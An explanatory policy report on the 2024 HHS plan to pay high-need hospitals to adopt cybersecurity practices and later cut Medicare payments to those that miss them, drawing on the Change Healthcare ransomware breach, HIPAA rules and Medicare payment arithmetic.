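# Hospital cybersecurity subsidies followed by Medicare penalties

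## How does Medicare pay hospitals, and which security rules bind them?

In March 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed paying about 2,000 high-need hospitals, meaning those with few resources, to adopt basic cybersecurity practices. HHS would later cut Medicare payments to hospitals that had not adopted them. The proposal raises the question of whether a government can get poorly defended organizations to protect themselves by paying first and penalizing later. That question also applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models, since they too hold things that outsiders would like to steal.

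Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency within HHS, runs it. Most American hospitals depend on Medicare for a large part of their income, so HHS can pressure nearly all of them by changing a payment formula.

### A fixed price per stay

For most hospitals, CMS sets the price of an inpatient stay in advance. If the care costs less than the price, the hospital keeps the difference, and if it costs more, the hospital usually absorbs the loss.

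The calculation starts with a standard base payment. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 through September 2026), this was $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital costs such as rent and interest, according to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a primer from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. CMS adjusts the base payment for local wages, then multiplies it by the weight assigned to the stay, which falls into one of 772 categories based on the patient's condition and treatment. For a stay with a weight of 1.5, a hospital in an area with average wages receives 1.5 times $6,753, or about $10,130, plus the capital payment. Hospitals that train doctors or treat many low-income patients get a percentage added, and CMS pays extra for the rare stay that costs the hospital far more than Medicare's usual payment.

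In a presentation to the commission, Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2025) put Medicare's inpatient payments at $104.6 billion for 6.5 million stays, or about $16,000 a stay. Most of the adjustments multiply the base payment, so a small percentage change in the base carries through to most of what a hospital receives.

CMS updates the base payment every October. It starts with the market basket, an index of the prices of the goods and labor that hospitals buy. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) projects a market basket increase of 3.2 percent for fiscal year 2027. Under the Affordable Care Act, CMS then subtracted 0.9 percentage points for productivity, on the assumption that hospitals, like other businesses, learn to do more with the same inputs. That left an increase of 2.3 percent. If a hospital's costs rise by 3.2 percent and it finds no savings, its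 costs grow faster than its base payment even when it gets the whole update.

None of this rewards a hospital for good security. Medicare pays a hospital that spends $300,000 on better defenses the same price per stay as a neighboring hospital that spends nothing on them.

Critical access hospitals are the main exception to the fixed price. These are small rural hospitals with no more than 25 inpatient beds, and most are a long drive from the next hospital. There are 1,378, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Payment for Rural or Geographically Isolated Hospitals, 2026*. Medicare pays each one 101 percent of the reasonable cost of treating its Medicare patients, though automatic federal budget cuts reduce this somewhat, according to MedPAC's *Critical Access Hospitals Payment System* (2025). The average critical access hospital received about $9 million from Medicare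 in 2023. In principle, Medicare covers its share of what such a hospital spends on security. The hospital still has to find the money first, and the hospital or other payers must cover the rest.

### The penalty that already exists

HHS planned to impose cybersecurity penalties through the existing Promoting Interoperability Program, under which CMS cuts payments to hospitals that do not make proper use of certified electronic health records. CMS set up the program's forerunner in 2011 to encourage hospitals to adopt these records, according to its *FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025).

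To pass, a hospital must use a certified record system and report to CMS on how it uses that system. CMS's *Calendar Year 2025 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide* (2025) lists the tasks: prescribing electronically, exchanging records with other providers, giving patients access to their information, and sending data to public health agencies. A hospital needed at least 70 of 105 possible points for 2025, and CMS raised the threshold to 80 for 2026. Hospitals must also submit a set of clinical quality measures.

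CMS describes the penalty for failure as a "three-quarter" reduction of the annual update, a phrase that is easy to misread as 0.75 percent. It means three quarters of the market basket increase. For fiscal year 2027 that is three quarters of 3.2 percent, or 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the whole 2.3 percent a hospital would otherwise have gained. The remaining quarter is at stake in a separate program that penalizes hospitals for not reporting data on the quality of care. The Illinois Health and Hospital Association worked out the combinations in IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), and the lawyers Franco and Hananoki (2026), in *CMS Releases Fiscal Year 2027 IPPS and LTCH Final Rule*, give the same results:

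| What the hospital did | Change in its payment rate, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|
| Met both programs' requirements | +2.3% |
| Failed only on quality reporting | +1.5% |
| Failed only on electronic records | −0.1% |
| Failed on both | −0.9% |

On the 2026 base payment, a loss of 2.4 percentage points comes to about $162 for a stay with a weight of 1. A hospital with 2,000 such stays a year would lose roughly $324,000. The two existing penalties together already put the entire market basket increase at risk, so any further penalty drawn from that increase must either overlap with them or lower payment rates further.

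For a critical access hospital, failure means Medicare pays 100 percent of its costs instead of 101 percent. The average such hospital loses at most about $90,000 a year.

For hospitals on the fixed price, the penalty comes well after the year it is based on. They had until March 2, 2026 to send CMS their data for 2025, and the results affect their payments from October 2026 through September 2027. CMS can excuse a hospital for a year if compliance would cause significant hardship, for example because the area lacks broadband, the hospital is bankrupt or it has had problems with its software vendor. The law limits each hospital to five of these exceptions.

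The program already has a weak security requirement. Each hospital must attest that it carried out or reviewed a security risk analysis during the year, a study of where its patient data is exposed. From 2026 it must also attest that it manages the risks. A "yes" earns no points, but a "no" reduces the hospital's entire score to zero. A hospital can truthfully answer "yes" and still have poor defenses, because the attestation doesn't require any particular defense.

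### The HIPAA Security Rule

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organization's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key to unlock them. Many attackers also copy the data first and threaten to publish it, so a victim with good backups may still face extortion.

Hospitals had a legal duty to guard against such attacks long before 2024. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) requires them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. Availability matters most during a ransomware attack, when doctors cannot open patients' charts. HHS published the final rule in February 2003. It covers health insurers, claims clearinghouses, and providers that send health information electronically in standard transactions such as billing. It also covers their business associates,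 which are outside companies that handle health information for them.

The rule as it stood in 2024 called for three kinds of safeguards. Administrative safeguards include analyzing and reducing risks, reviewing audit logs and disciplining staff who break the rules. Physical safeguards protect buildings and equipment. Technical safeguards include controls on who can open a record and protection for data in transit.

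Much of the rule leaves room for judgment. It marks some specifications as "required" and others as "addressable". According to *Security Rule*, an unofficial digest of the regulation, an organization must assess each addressable measure and adopt it if it is reasonable, or otherwise document why not and put an alternative in place. That flexibility made sense for a regulation that covers both solo medical practices and national insurers, but it also means that two hospitals can both comply while one is much easier to break into. For example, the law firm Mintz notes in *HHS Health Care Cybersecurity Performance Goals* that the rule does not expressly require multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password.

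HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, as the compliance vendor SaltyCloud's *HIPAA Security Rule* guide notes. It investigates breaches and complaints and can impose fines, so it deals with organizations one at a time, often after the damage is done. For Medicare's payment penalties, by contrast, CMS checks every hospital every year and lowers the payment rate of each one that fails. HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but will not finish it before July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

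### The twenty performance goals

On January 24, 2024, HHS published a more specific list, the cybersecurity performance goals (CPGs). It adapted them from a general list for critical infrastructure by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defense, and chose them to counter the common ways into American hospitals. Ten are "essential", which HHS intends as a floor. In plain words, they ask a hospital to:

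1. Fix known flaws in systems that outsiders can reach from the internet.
2. Protect email against phishing, spoofing and fraud.
3. Use multifactor authentication on accounts that people can reach from the internet.
4. Train staff in basic security.
5. Encrypt sensitive data as it moves across networks.
6. Promptly shut off the access of employees, contractors and volunteers who leave.
7. Have a plan for responding to an attack and recovering from it.
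8. Give each user a separate login, so that unusual activity stands out.
9. Keep administrators' everyday accounts apart from the accounts that control the system.
10. Identify and reduce the risks that come with vendors' products and services.

The other ten are "enhanced", for hospitals that already have the basics:

1. Keep an inventory of every device and system, including those that nobody officially approved.
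2. Learn quickly about flaws in vendors' products, and respond to them.
3. Learn quickly about breaches at vendors, and respond to them.
4. Test defenses with simulated attacks.
5. Quickly fix the most serious weaknesses that the tests turn up.
6. Watch computers and other devices for the methods that attackers are known to use.
7. Divide the network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest.
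8. Collect activity logs from across the network.
9. Rehearse and update the response plans for likely attacks.
10. Define secure settings for devices and keep to them.

A 25-bed hospital might have a radiologist who reads scans from home. If only a password protects the connection, anyone who tricks the radiologist into revealing it can get in. To meet the third essential goal, the hospital has to add a second check, such as a physical security key. It also has to find and protect every similar entry point, perhaps including webmail and the link the scanner's manufacturer uses to service the machine. It must enroll the staff and decide what to do about old equipment that cannot handle a second check. HHS's *HPH Cybersecurity Performance Goals* page allows for such equipment by limiting the measure to cases "where safe and technically capable". The work is manageable, but a hospital that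 small may have very few people to do it.

HHS links each goal to detailed technical standards, but the goals themselves are broad. They set no deadline for fixing a known flaw and no minimum share of accounts that need a second check. This is reasonable for voluntary advice, but before CMS could cut payments to hospitals that miss the goals, it would have to decide what counts as meeting each one and what evidence a hospital must show.

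When HHS released the goals, Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm said the department was looking to propose "new enforceable cybersecurity standards across HHS policies and programs" that would draw on them, according to the trade group America's Essential Hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA) welcomed the goals as voluntary practices and recommended that hospitals' technology suppliers and business associates adopt them too.

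CISA has since updated the list on which HHS based its goals. The new version, which AHA (2025) reported in December 2025, puts more emphasis on governance, meaning who in an organization is responsible for security. HHS does not appear to have revised its own goals. Its website still listed the original twenty in May 2026. In October 2026, HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response promoted the goals again for Cybersecurity Awareness Month, and ASPR (2026) still called them "voluntary".

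## What did the Change Healthcare breach show about where the risk lies?

On February 21, 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, an outside company that handles billing and related paperwork for much of American medicine. Hospitals were in the third week of the resulting payment crisis when HHS published its plan in March. Their main lobby group soon objected that HHS was threatening to penalize the wrong organizations.

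### A company in the middle

Change carries information and money between health care providers and insurers. When a patient arrives, hospital staff may use Change's systems to check the patient's insurance and get the insurer's approval for a treatment. Afterwards the hospital sends its bill, known as a claim, through Change to the insurer, and the payment may come back the same way. The industry calls a company that passes on claims a clearinghouse. Pharmacists use a similar link to find out what an insurer will pay for a prescription.

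Change handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records, according to *Testimony of the American Hospital Association* (Riggi, 2024). In *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, Witty (2024), then chief executive of Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, put Change's payment processing at about 6 percent of all payments. That figure understates how far hospitals relied on Change, because an insurer will not pay a claim it never receives, even if another company would have handled the payment.

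UnitedHealth, which also owns the country's largest health insurer, bought Change in late 2022 after the Justice Department failed to block the deal in court, as Fierce Healthcare reported. AHA had objected to the purchase in 2021. Riggi told Congress that the Justice Department, during its investigation, found an internal Change document stating that the health care system "would not work without Change Healthcare".

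A clearinghouse is useful because a hospital can reach many insurers through one connection. When that connection fails, the hospital loses access to all of them at once and can't quickly set up a replacement.

### From a stolen login to a national outage

Witty described the attack to the Senate Finance Committee on May 1, 2024. On February 12, intruders entered a Change portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops. They needed only stolen login details because the portal did not have multifactor authentication. The intruders then moved through Change's systems and copied data. Nine days after they got in, a criminal group known as ALPHV or BlackCat encrypted the systems.

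UnitedHealth did not yet know how the intruders had entered, so it cut the connections to Change's data centers itself. Witty said this kept the ransomware from spreading and that UnitedHealth had found no sign of it beyond Change. The disconnection also immediately cut off service to Change's customers. Engineers then replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data center network. By March 7, 99 percent of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. Payment processing was still at only about 86 percent of its earlier level when Witty testified, ten weeks after the attack.

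Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the committee, said that "cybersecurity 101" could have stopped the hack, according to Medical Economics' *Change Healthcare CEO Witty apologizes for effects of massive cyberattack* (2024). Witty wrote in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* that UnitedHealth's policy already required multifactor authentication on applications that outsiders could reach, but that the intruders came in through an old server the company had acquired with Change. Two shareholder groups have since alleged in a lawsuit that UnitedHealth ignored security lapses before the attack, according to Hughes (2026) in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*.

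This matters for any mandate on hospitals or their suppliers. If a regulator had asked Change only whether it had a multifactor authentication policy, Change could truthfully have said yes. Someone would have had to check the servers to find where the policy wasn't being followed.

The testimony also showed that the attackers needed little skill to get in, though they may well have been skilled once they were inside. In March, before the details were known, the health economist Neprash (2024) had supposed in *The Policy Implications of the Change Healthcare Cyberattack* that they got through "likely well-developed" defenses.

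### The ransom, the records and the bill

Witty decided to pay the ransom and told senators it was $22 million, according to Southwick (2024). The payment was supposed to make the criminals delete the stolen data. Ransomware groups often work with affiliates, who carry out the break-in for a share of the proceeds. But BlackCat kept all the money and shut down, HIPAA Journal reported. The unpaid affiliate still had a copy of the data and took it to another group, RansomHub, which demanded a second ransom. UnitedHealth did not pay again.

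Change took almost a year and a half to settle on how many people the breach affected. It first reported a placeholder of 500 to HHS in July 2024. It raised the estimate to about 190 million in January 2025 and to 192.7 million that July, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. That is more than half the US population. The count appears to be final, since UnitedHealth was closing its call center for the attack that August, according to TechTarget's *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million* (2025).

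The ransom was a tiny part of the cost. UnitedHealth Group's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, put the attack's impact in 2024 at $3.09 billion. Of this, $2.22 billion was the cost of responding, including help for hospitals and doctors, and $867 million was lost revenue. According to its *Form 10-K*, the company set aside another $799 million in late 2025, mostly to cover loans to care providers and other customer balances that it did not expect to collect. In its January 2026 results, UnitedHealth Group described the $799 million as the final direct costs. The two amounts total about $3.9 billion.

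UnitedHealth could afford the attack, whose 2024 impact was less than a tenth of that year's operating earnings of $32.3 billion. Riggi pointed out that a month after the attack, the company told the regulator it had not found the incident reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. By then, many of its customers were short of cash. When a company's security failure costs other organizations so much, the company's own losses give it too little reason to prevent one. This is a better argument for regulating intermediaries than the size of the breach.

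### What the outage did to hospitals

From March 9 to 12, 2024, AHA surveyed hospitals about the attack and received responses covering 960 of them. The results appear in the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024):

- 94 percent reported a financial impact, and more than half of all respondents called it "significant or serious".
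- 82 percent reported an effect on cash flow. Among these, more than a third said it touched over half of their revenue, and nearly 60 percent put the effect at $1 million a day or more.
- 74 percent reported a direct impact on patient care. Nearly 40 percent said that patients had trouble getting care because insurers' approvals were late.
- 67 percent found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse.

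In AHA's survey, a third of the hospitals with cash-flow problems had more than half of their revenue disrupted. That is about 27 percent of the hospitals that replied, but AHA later told Congress it was a third of all respondents. AHA sent the survey to every American hospital, and those in trouble had more reason to reply. The percentages are good evidence that the damage was widespread, but they may overstate how common it was.

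A second survey gives a better idea of how badly patients were affected. CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, asked its members to rate the impact on patient care. Forty percent said "somewhat", 25 percent said "moderately", and 20 percent chose one of the two most serious ratings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care*. Only 13 percent saw no impact. An executive at the hospital system MedStar Health told Congress about patients who could not fill prescriptions or had to pay full price themselves, and about patients on chemotherapy drugs who were looking for a way to pay.

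There is no firm total for the money that hospitals and doctors were missing. Neprash cited estimates of $25 million to $100 million a day. The AHA survey implies far more, because if nearly 60 percent of the hospitals with cash-flow problems were each short by $1 million a day, those hospitals alone were short by over $400 million a day. According to Riggi, Kodiak Solutions, which analyzes hospital billing, found that claims submitted by its clients, including 1,850 hospitals, had fallen by $6.3 billion. Much of this revenue was delayed rather than lost, but a delay can still leave a hospital unable to meet its payroll.

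On March 9, CMS offered hospitals and other providers up to 30 days' worth of Medicare payments in advance, to be repaid within 90 days. By mid-June it had advanced more than $2.55 billion to over 4,200 hospitals and similar providers, plus $717 million to doctors and other suppliers, and had recovered over 96 percent of the money, according to CMS (2024). These advances were loans to keep hospitals open and did not fund security improvements.

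UnitedHealth lent providers more than Medicare did. Its loans reached $9.0 billion in 2024, and providers had repaid half by the end of the year. But the loans were slow to reach hospitals on a useful scale. In the March survey, only 22 percent of hospitals were taking part in the program, and 81 percent said it would have offered them no more than a tenth of the revenue they were losing, according to the American Hospital Association's (2024) letter to the House Ways and Means Committee. Witty admitted that some early estimates of providers' needs had been too low.

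### The hospital association's objection

The AHA sent that letter on March 19, the day before the committee held a hearing on the HHS budget. It supported the cybersecurity performance goals as voluntary practices but opposed penalties for missing them. It argued that hospitals were the victims of a crime and that HHS was treating them as though they were at fault. A cut in Medicare payments would also take money that a hospital could have spent on security.

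The American Hospital Association's central claim was that the main source of risk is "third party technology and service providers" rather than hospitals' own systems. As evidence, it said that over 95 percent of the most significant health data breaches of 2023 were related to business associates and other non-hospital organizations.

The 95 percent figure is a share of the breaches that exposed more than 1 million records, not of stolen records or people affected. The letter didn't list those breaches, so readers can't check how AHA classified each one. "Non-hospital" is also a much wider category than "vendor". It includes CMS itself, which had one of the 20 largest breaches of the year.

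The million-record cutoff excludes almost every attack on a small hospital, however long the attack shuts the place down. A 25-bed hospital almost certainly doesn't hold a million records, while a company that serves hundreds of hospitals easily can. Most attacks fall well below the cutoff. The American Hospital Association (2025) counted 364 hacking incidents that organizations reported to HHS in the first nine months of 2025. They affected about 33 million people, an average of roughly 91,000 per incident.

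AHA has since used a different measure, estimating in the same 2025 article that over 80 percent of stolen health records were taken from organizations other than hospitals, again including insurers and other providers as well as vendors. Because this figure counts records, a few very large breaches dominate it. Hackers took the records of 259 million people in 2024, and Change accounted for 192.7 million of them, or 74 percent.

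Both figures support a narrower conclusion than AHA's. Most of the health data that criminals steal in bulk is held outside hospitals, so a policy meant mainly to protect patients' privacy should start with the companies that hold it. As recently as September 2026, McKesson, a large distributor of drugs and medical supplies, confirmed a data theft that involved third-party apps (Mukherjee, 2026, *McKesson confirms data theft in cyberattack involving third-party apps*). Neither figure, however, measures how often attacks interrupt care, or for how long.

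### When the hospital itself is the target

One week after Witty testified, Ascension, a Catholic nonprofit that then ran about 140 hospitals, discovered a ransomware attack on its network. Its doctors and nurses lost access to electronic records and went back to paper. Some of its hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere and postponed non-urgent procedures. Ascension finished restoring the electronic records at all its hospitals in mid-June. It said the attackers got in after an employee mistakenly downloaded a malicious file, and it later reported that the breach affected about 5.6 million people.

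The attack on Ascension took away the tools staff were using to treat patients, and it didn't take a vendor's outage to do this. The Change attack left hospitals' own systems running, and the harm to patients came mostly through late approvals, unfilled prescriptions and lack of money.

An attack before Ascension's had also forced the country's second-largest hospital system to divert ambulances and cancel surgeries, Neprash wrote. In her research on hospital ransomware attacks, the average disruption lasted two to three weeks and cost the hospital about 1 percent of its annual revenue. That can turn a small surplus into a loss.

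Even if the AHA is right about where most stolen records come from, hospitals still have good reason to defend their own systems. Its objection is a better argument for covering vendors too than for exempting hospitals.

### What a hospital can do about its vendors

One of the essential HHS goals and two of the enhanced ones address risks from vendors. A hospital that took that essential goal seriously before February 2024 might have arranged a second clearinghouse or planned another way to send claims.

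The vendor goal could have helped hospitals get through the Change Healthcare outage, but it probably would not have prevented it. The effects of the outage varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its backup vendors and how heavily it relied on Change, according to an article by the American Hospital Association. A high-need hospital lacks large reserves. It also has little power to dictate security terms to a company like UnitedHealth, which had over $370 billion in revenue in 2023, and it could hardly have discovered that one old server lacked a second login check.

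Multifactor authentication, the control missing at Change, is also on the essential list. The breach is therefore evidence that HHS chose a sensible practice to require. But the penalties would have fallen on hospitals, which could not have applied that practice at Change. The intruders could still have logged in to Change's portal even if every hospital in the country had met all ten essential goals.

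Two of the enhanced goals are also relevant. The intruders spent nine days inside Change's systems and moved from one to another. Dividing the network might have confined them, and monitoring for known methods of attack might have exposed them. Both practices seem basic for a company that thousands of hospitals depend on.

### Whom HHS could reach

HHS had a practical reason to choose hospitals, since CMS pays them and can therefore pay them less. Change earned its money from the hospitals, pharmacies and insurers that used its services, so a cut in what Medicare pays for hospital stays would not have directly cost it anything.

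HHS had authority over Change through the HIPAA Security Rule, and its Office for Civil Rights opened an investigation of Change and UnitedHealth in March 2024. But the rule did not expressly require the missing control, and an investigation opened after a breach is too late to help hospitals that have already stopped getting paid. HHS would need a stricter Security Rule or a new law to require specific practices from such companies before a breach. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would cover business associates.

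The case for offering subsidies before penalties is also much weaker for a company like Change. Its parent made $22 billion in profit the year before the attack and already had a policy that required the missing control. It needed someone to make sure it followed that policy. A small rural hospital may know just as well what it should do but lack the staff and money to do it. Neprash similarly suggested that rules borrowed from financial regulation might suit large intermediaries but not other health organizations. She also favored minimum standards with financial incentives across the sector, and wanted HHS to enforce them sooner than its proposed start date of fiscal year 2029.

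Witty told the Senate committee that UnitedHealth also supported mandatory minimum security standards for the whole industry, with funding and training for institutions that needed help, such as rural hospitals.

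## What did HHS propose in 2024, and how would the payments and penalties have worked?

HHS described this combination of payments and penalties on December 6, 2023, eleven weeks before the Change Healthcare outage began. It published its plan on March 11, 2024, nineteen days after the outage began, but the plan did not originate as a response to the breach.

### A plan older than the breach

The December document was a concept paper, which stated what HHS intended to do but had no legal force. It built on President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Brach Eichler's *HHS Concept Paper* (2024), a law firm's summary, reproduces HHS's reasons for acting. Large data breaches reported by health organizations had risen 93 percent, from 369 in 2018 to 712 in 2022, and those involving ransomware had risen 278 percent. HHS also described outages that lasted weeks and the danger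 to communities that depend on a local emergency department or cancer center.

The breach counts include insurers and outside companies as well as hospitals, so they don't show that hospitals were the main source of the problem. The better reason for starting with hospitals was the harm to patients when a hospital has to shut down its systems.

HHS planned to begin with voluntary cybersecurity goals. It would then ask Congress for the authority and money to help hospitals meet them, and would write the goals into enforceable rules. It also wanted to make its preparedness office, ASPR, a "one-stop shop" where health organizations could get help with security.

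The money was to fund two programs, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Plans to Offer Incentives for Cybersecurity Improvements* (2023). One would help hospitals with few resources cover the upfront cost of essential cybersecurity practices, and the other would encourage all hospitals to invest in more advanced ones. In the long term, HHS wanted to impose "financial consequences" on hospitals that did not meet the new requirements.

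HHS published the twenty goals on January 24, 2024. The American Hospital Association, which soon opposed the penalties, had commented on the draft as a member of an industry working group, according to AHA (2024).

The budget request for fiscal year 2025, which followed in March, set amounts and dates for the two programs. HHS had therefore settled on the plan's structure before hackers broke into Change Healthcare.

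The breach seems to have made the White House more impatient. On May 9, 2024, Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, said the administration wanted minimum standards for hospitals "in the near term", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House to Push Cybersecurity Standards on Hospitals* (2024). The March plan would not have penalized any hospital until October 2028.

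### The schedule

HHS described the plan in its Budget in Brief, a summary of its requests to Congress. The table follows *Highlights of the Administration’s FY 2025 Budget* (2024), which HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, based on that document.

| Fiscal years | Payments to hospitals | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028 (from October 2026) | $800 million for about 2,000 high-need hospitals, to adopt essential practices | None |
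| 2029 and 2030 (from October 2028) | $500 million for all hospitals, to adopt enhanced practices | For missing essential practices: up to 100 percent of the market basket increase. Critical access hospitals: up to 1 percent of payments |
| 2031 onward (from October 2030) | None | As in 2029, plus up to 1 percent off the base payment. The cap for critical access hospitals stays at 1 percent. Enhanced practices may also become mandatory |

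Only the high-need hospitals would have received money for the essential practices. Medicare pays more than 4,000 general hospitals, so more than half of them would have faced the 2029 penalties without any such payment, though with four and a half years' notice.

The $500 million for enhanced practices would have been open to every hospital. If 4,000 hospitals had shared it equally, each would have received only $125,000.

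Accounts of the plan differ on whether hospitals would necessarily have faced penalties from 2031 for failing to adopt the enhanced practices. HFMA's summary says they would have. *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from Health-ISAC, the health sector's group for sharing information about cyber threats, describes the penalties as something CMS could choose to impose. Mintz and Healthcare Dive describe them the same way, so this version is more likely to be right. It would have left hospitals unsure whether they would eventually have to meet ten goals, all twenty or some number in between.

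HHS proposed only maximum penalties, so a hospital with nine of the ten essential practices might have lost the whole market basket increase, a tenth of it, or nothing.

For critical access hospitals, the 1 percent cap applied to all penalties under the Promoting Interoperability Program combined. A hospital already losing the full 1 percent over its electronic records would have lost nothing more by also ignoring the security practices.

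### Where the money would come from

Both sums were to come from Medicare's Hospital Insurance Trust Fund, which pays for inpatient stays and gets most of its income from payroll taxes. The fund took in $424 billion in 2023 and paid out $410 billion, according to HFMA's summary. The $1.3 billion HHS wanted over four years was about 0.3 percent of the fund's 2023 spending. The same budget would have kept the fund solvent indefinitely, partly by raising more from people with high incomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

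The penalties would have left more money in the same fund, because CMS would have paid penalized hospitals at a lower rate.

HHS does not seem to have counted on any such savings. HFMA's summary gives the plan's cost as $1.098 billion through 2029 and $1.348 billion through 2034. The difference of $250 million is exactly half of the money for enhanced practices. HHS would still have had to pay that half in 2030 if it had split the money evenly over two years, in which case the totals include no savings from penalties after 2029.

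Those savings could have been large. Medicare pays about $105 billion a year for inpatient stays. If hospitals receiving 5 percent of that money had lost the full market basket increase, Medicare would have saved about $167 million a year at 2027 rates. Either HHS expected almost every hospital to comply, or it did not try to predict how many would fail.

### What needed an act of Congress

A president's budget is a request, and as CHIME (2024) reminded its members, "spending decisions are ultimately up to Congress". Medicare makes payments according to criteria in its authorizing laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Health and Human Services* explains, so HHS could not use trust fund money for better security on its own authority. HHS had acknowledged in the concept paper that it needed new authority and funding. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner later proposed a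 Medicare program for hospital cybersecurity in a bill.

The penalties may not have needed a new law. Xavier Becerra, then the HHS secretary, said on the day the budget was released that they could come through Congress or through rulemaking, depending on how fast lawmakers moved, Healthcare Dive reported. Rulemaking is the process by which an agency writes binding regulations under existing laws.

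Becerra's claim was plausible for a weaker version of the penalties. CMS already decides much of what a hospital must do to pass the Promoting Interoperability Program. It might have added some of the security practices to those requirements and enforced them with the existing penalty, which is the loss of three quarters of the market basket increase. In its proposed hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2025, CMS wrote that it intended to consider how the program could "promote cybersecurity best practices", according to CHIME's *Cheat Sheet* (2024). But Congress set the size of the existing penalty, so CMS probably could not have withheld the whole increase or cut the base payment on its own.

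HHS could perhaps have imposed some penalties without Congress, but it could not have made the payments. If Congress had done nothing and HHS had gone ahead by regulation, the poorest hospitals would have had to meet the requirements without the payments that were supposed to come first.

### What a failing hospital would have lost

The $800 million would average $400,000 for each of the 2,000 hospitals, or $200,000 a year over two fiscal years.

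To compare this with the penalties, take two hospitals that Medicare pays a fixed price per stay. One receives $10 million a year in Medicare base payments and the other receives $100 million. Suppose the rates for fiscal year 2027 still apply when the penalties begin, with a market basket increase of 3.2 percent that the productivity deduction reduces to a raise of 2.3 percent.

A hospital that misses the essential practices and gets the maximum penalty loses the entire 3.2 percent. CMS still makes the productivity deduction, so the hospital's raise of 2.3 percent becomes a cut of 0.9 percent. The smaller hospital loses 3.2 percent of $10 million, or $320,000 a year. From 2031, it can lose another 1 percent of its base payments, or $100,000, which increases the cut to 1.9 percent.

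The table shows these amounts for both hospitals, assuming that their Medicare payments don't grow and that each penalty lowers the rate for only one year.

| | Hospital with $10 million in base payments | Hospital with $100 million in base payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average first payment, if high-need | $400,000 once | $400,000 once |
| Maximum penalty in 2029 and in 2030 | $320,000 a year | $3.2 million a year |
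| Maximum penalty from 2031 | $420,000 a year | $4.2 million a year |
| Total lost by failing in 2029, 2030 and 2031 | $1.06 million | $10.6 million |

The penalty grows with a hospital's Medicare revenue, while the average payment is the same in both columns. HHS might have given larger hospitals more, but the total was fixed at $800 million, so smaller ones would then have received less.

A hospital with $12.5 million in base payments would have lost as much to one year's penalty in 2029 as the entire average subsidy. A hospital with higher base payments that took the subsidy and still failed to meet the requirements would have been worse off within a year than if the program had never existed. For a large hospital, the subsidy would have been small compared with the penalty, and many large hospitals would not have counted as high-need.

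For critical access hospitals, the penalty was small compared with the subsidy. A 1 percent reduction would cost the average one about $90,000 a year, so an average first payment of $400,000 would cover more than four years of penalties. If keeping up the practices cost such a hospital more than the penalty, it could save money by accepting the penalty, as long as it wasn't attacked.

These may well have been most of the hospitals that HHS meant to help first, so the penalty would have been weakest for those it considered least able to protect themselves. This is defensible, because a small rural hospital may close if it loses much revenue. But HHS would have depended mainly on the subsidy to change what those hospitals did.

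### What HHS left open

HHS did not say which hospitals were "high-need". CHIME tried to work it out by counting the hospitals in five Medicare categories for rural hospitals, including critical access hospitals. It found 2,081, or 1,977 after removing those that had closed since 2005. Both counts are close to HHS's figure of about 2,000, which suggests HHS may have counted this way, but CHIME said this was unclear.

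If it had, about 70 percent of the high-need hospitals would have been critical access hospitals, of which there are now 1,378. A hospital in a poor part of a large city would have received nothing for essential practices, even if it had little money. If HHS had instead ranked hospitals by their finances, it would have chosen a different group, with more hospitals facing the full penalty.

HHS also did not explain how a hospital would prove that it had adopted a practice. In the existing program, hospitals attest that they have done something or report data about it, according to CMS's *Submission of Information for the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program* (2024). Attestation takes little effort, but a hospital executive could attest in good faith and still overlook an old server with no second login check, like the one at Change.

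Better evidence would have cost more. CMS could have asked hospitals for the results of automated scans, which can find known flaws in systems exposed to the internet but cannot show whether a hospital promptly closes the accounts of people who leave. It could have required an outside auditor to check a sample of accounts and machines, but the fee could have used up a good part of a small hospital's subsidy.

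It is also unclear who would have checked whether thousands of hospitals had adopted the goals. CHIME's list of the cybersecurity spending in the same budget includes $141 million for the office that runs HHS's own information technology and $12 million for ASPR. HHS planned to use the ASPR money for coordination, guidance and technical assistance, according to Health-ISAC. The Office for Civil Rights was to get $17 million more to handle a growing HIPAA caseload. None of these items was for checking hospitals' adoption of the goals.

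Hospitals also could not be sure how the new penalties would combine with the old ones. Health-ISAC quotes HHS as placing them within the Promoting Interoperability Program, but in May 2024 CHIME still thought CMS might create a separate program. Failing both the electronic records and quality reporting requirements already costs a hospital its whole market basket increase. If a hospital also failed the security requirements in 2029, CMS would cut its payment rate, using 2027 rates, by 0.9 percent if the penalties overlapped and by 4.1 percent if CMS added them together. HFMA's summary mentions a cap on combined penalties only for critical access hospitals.

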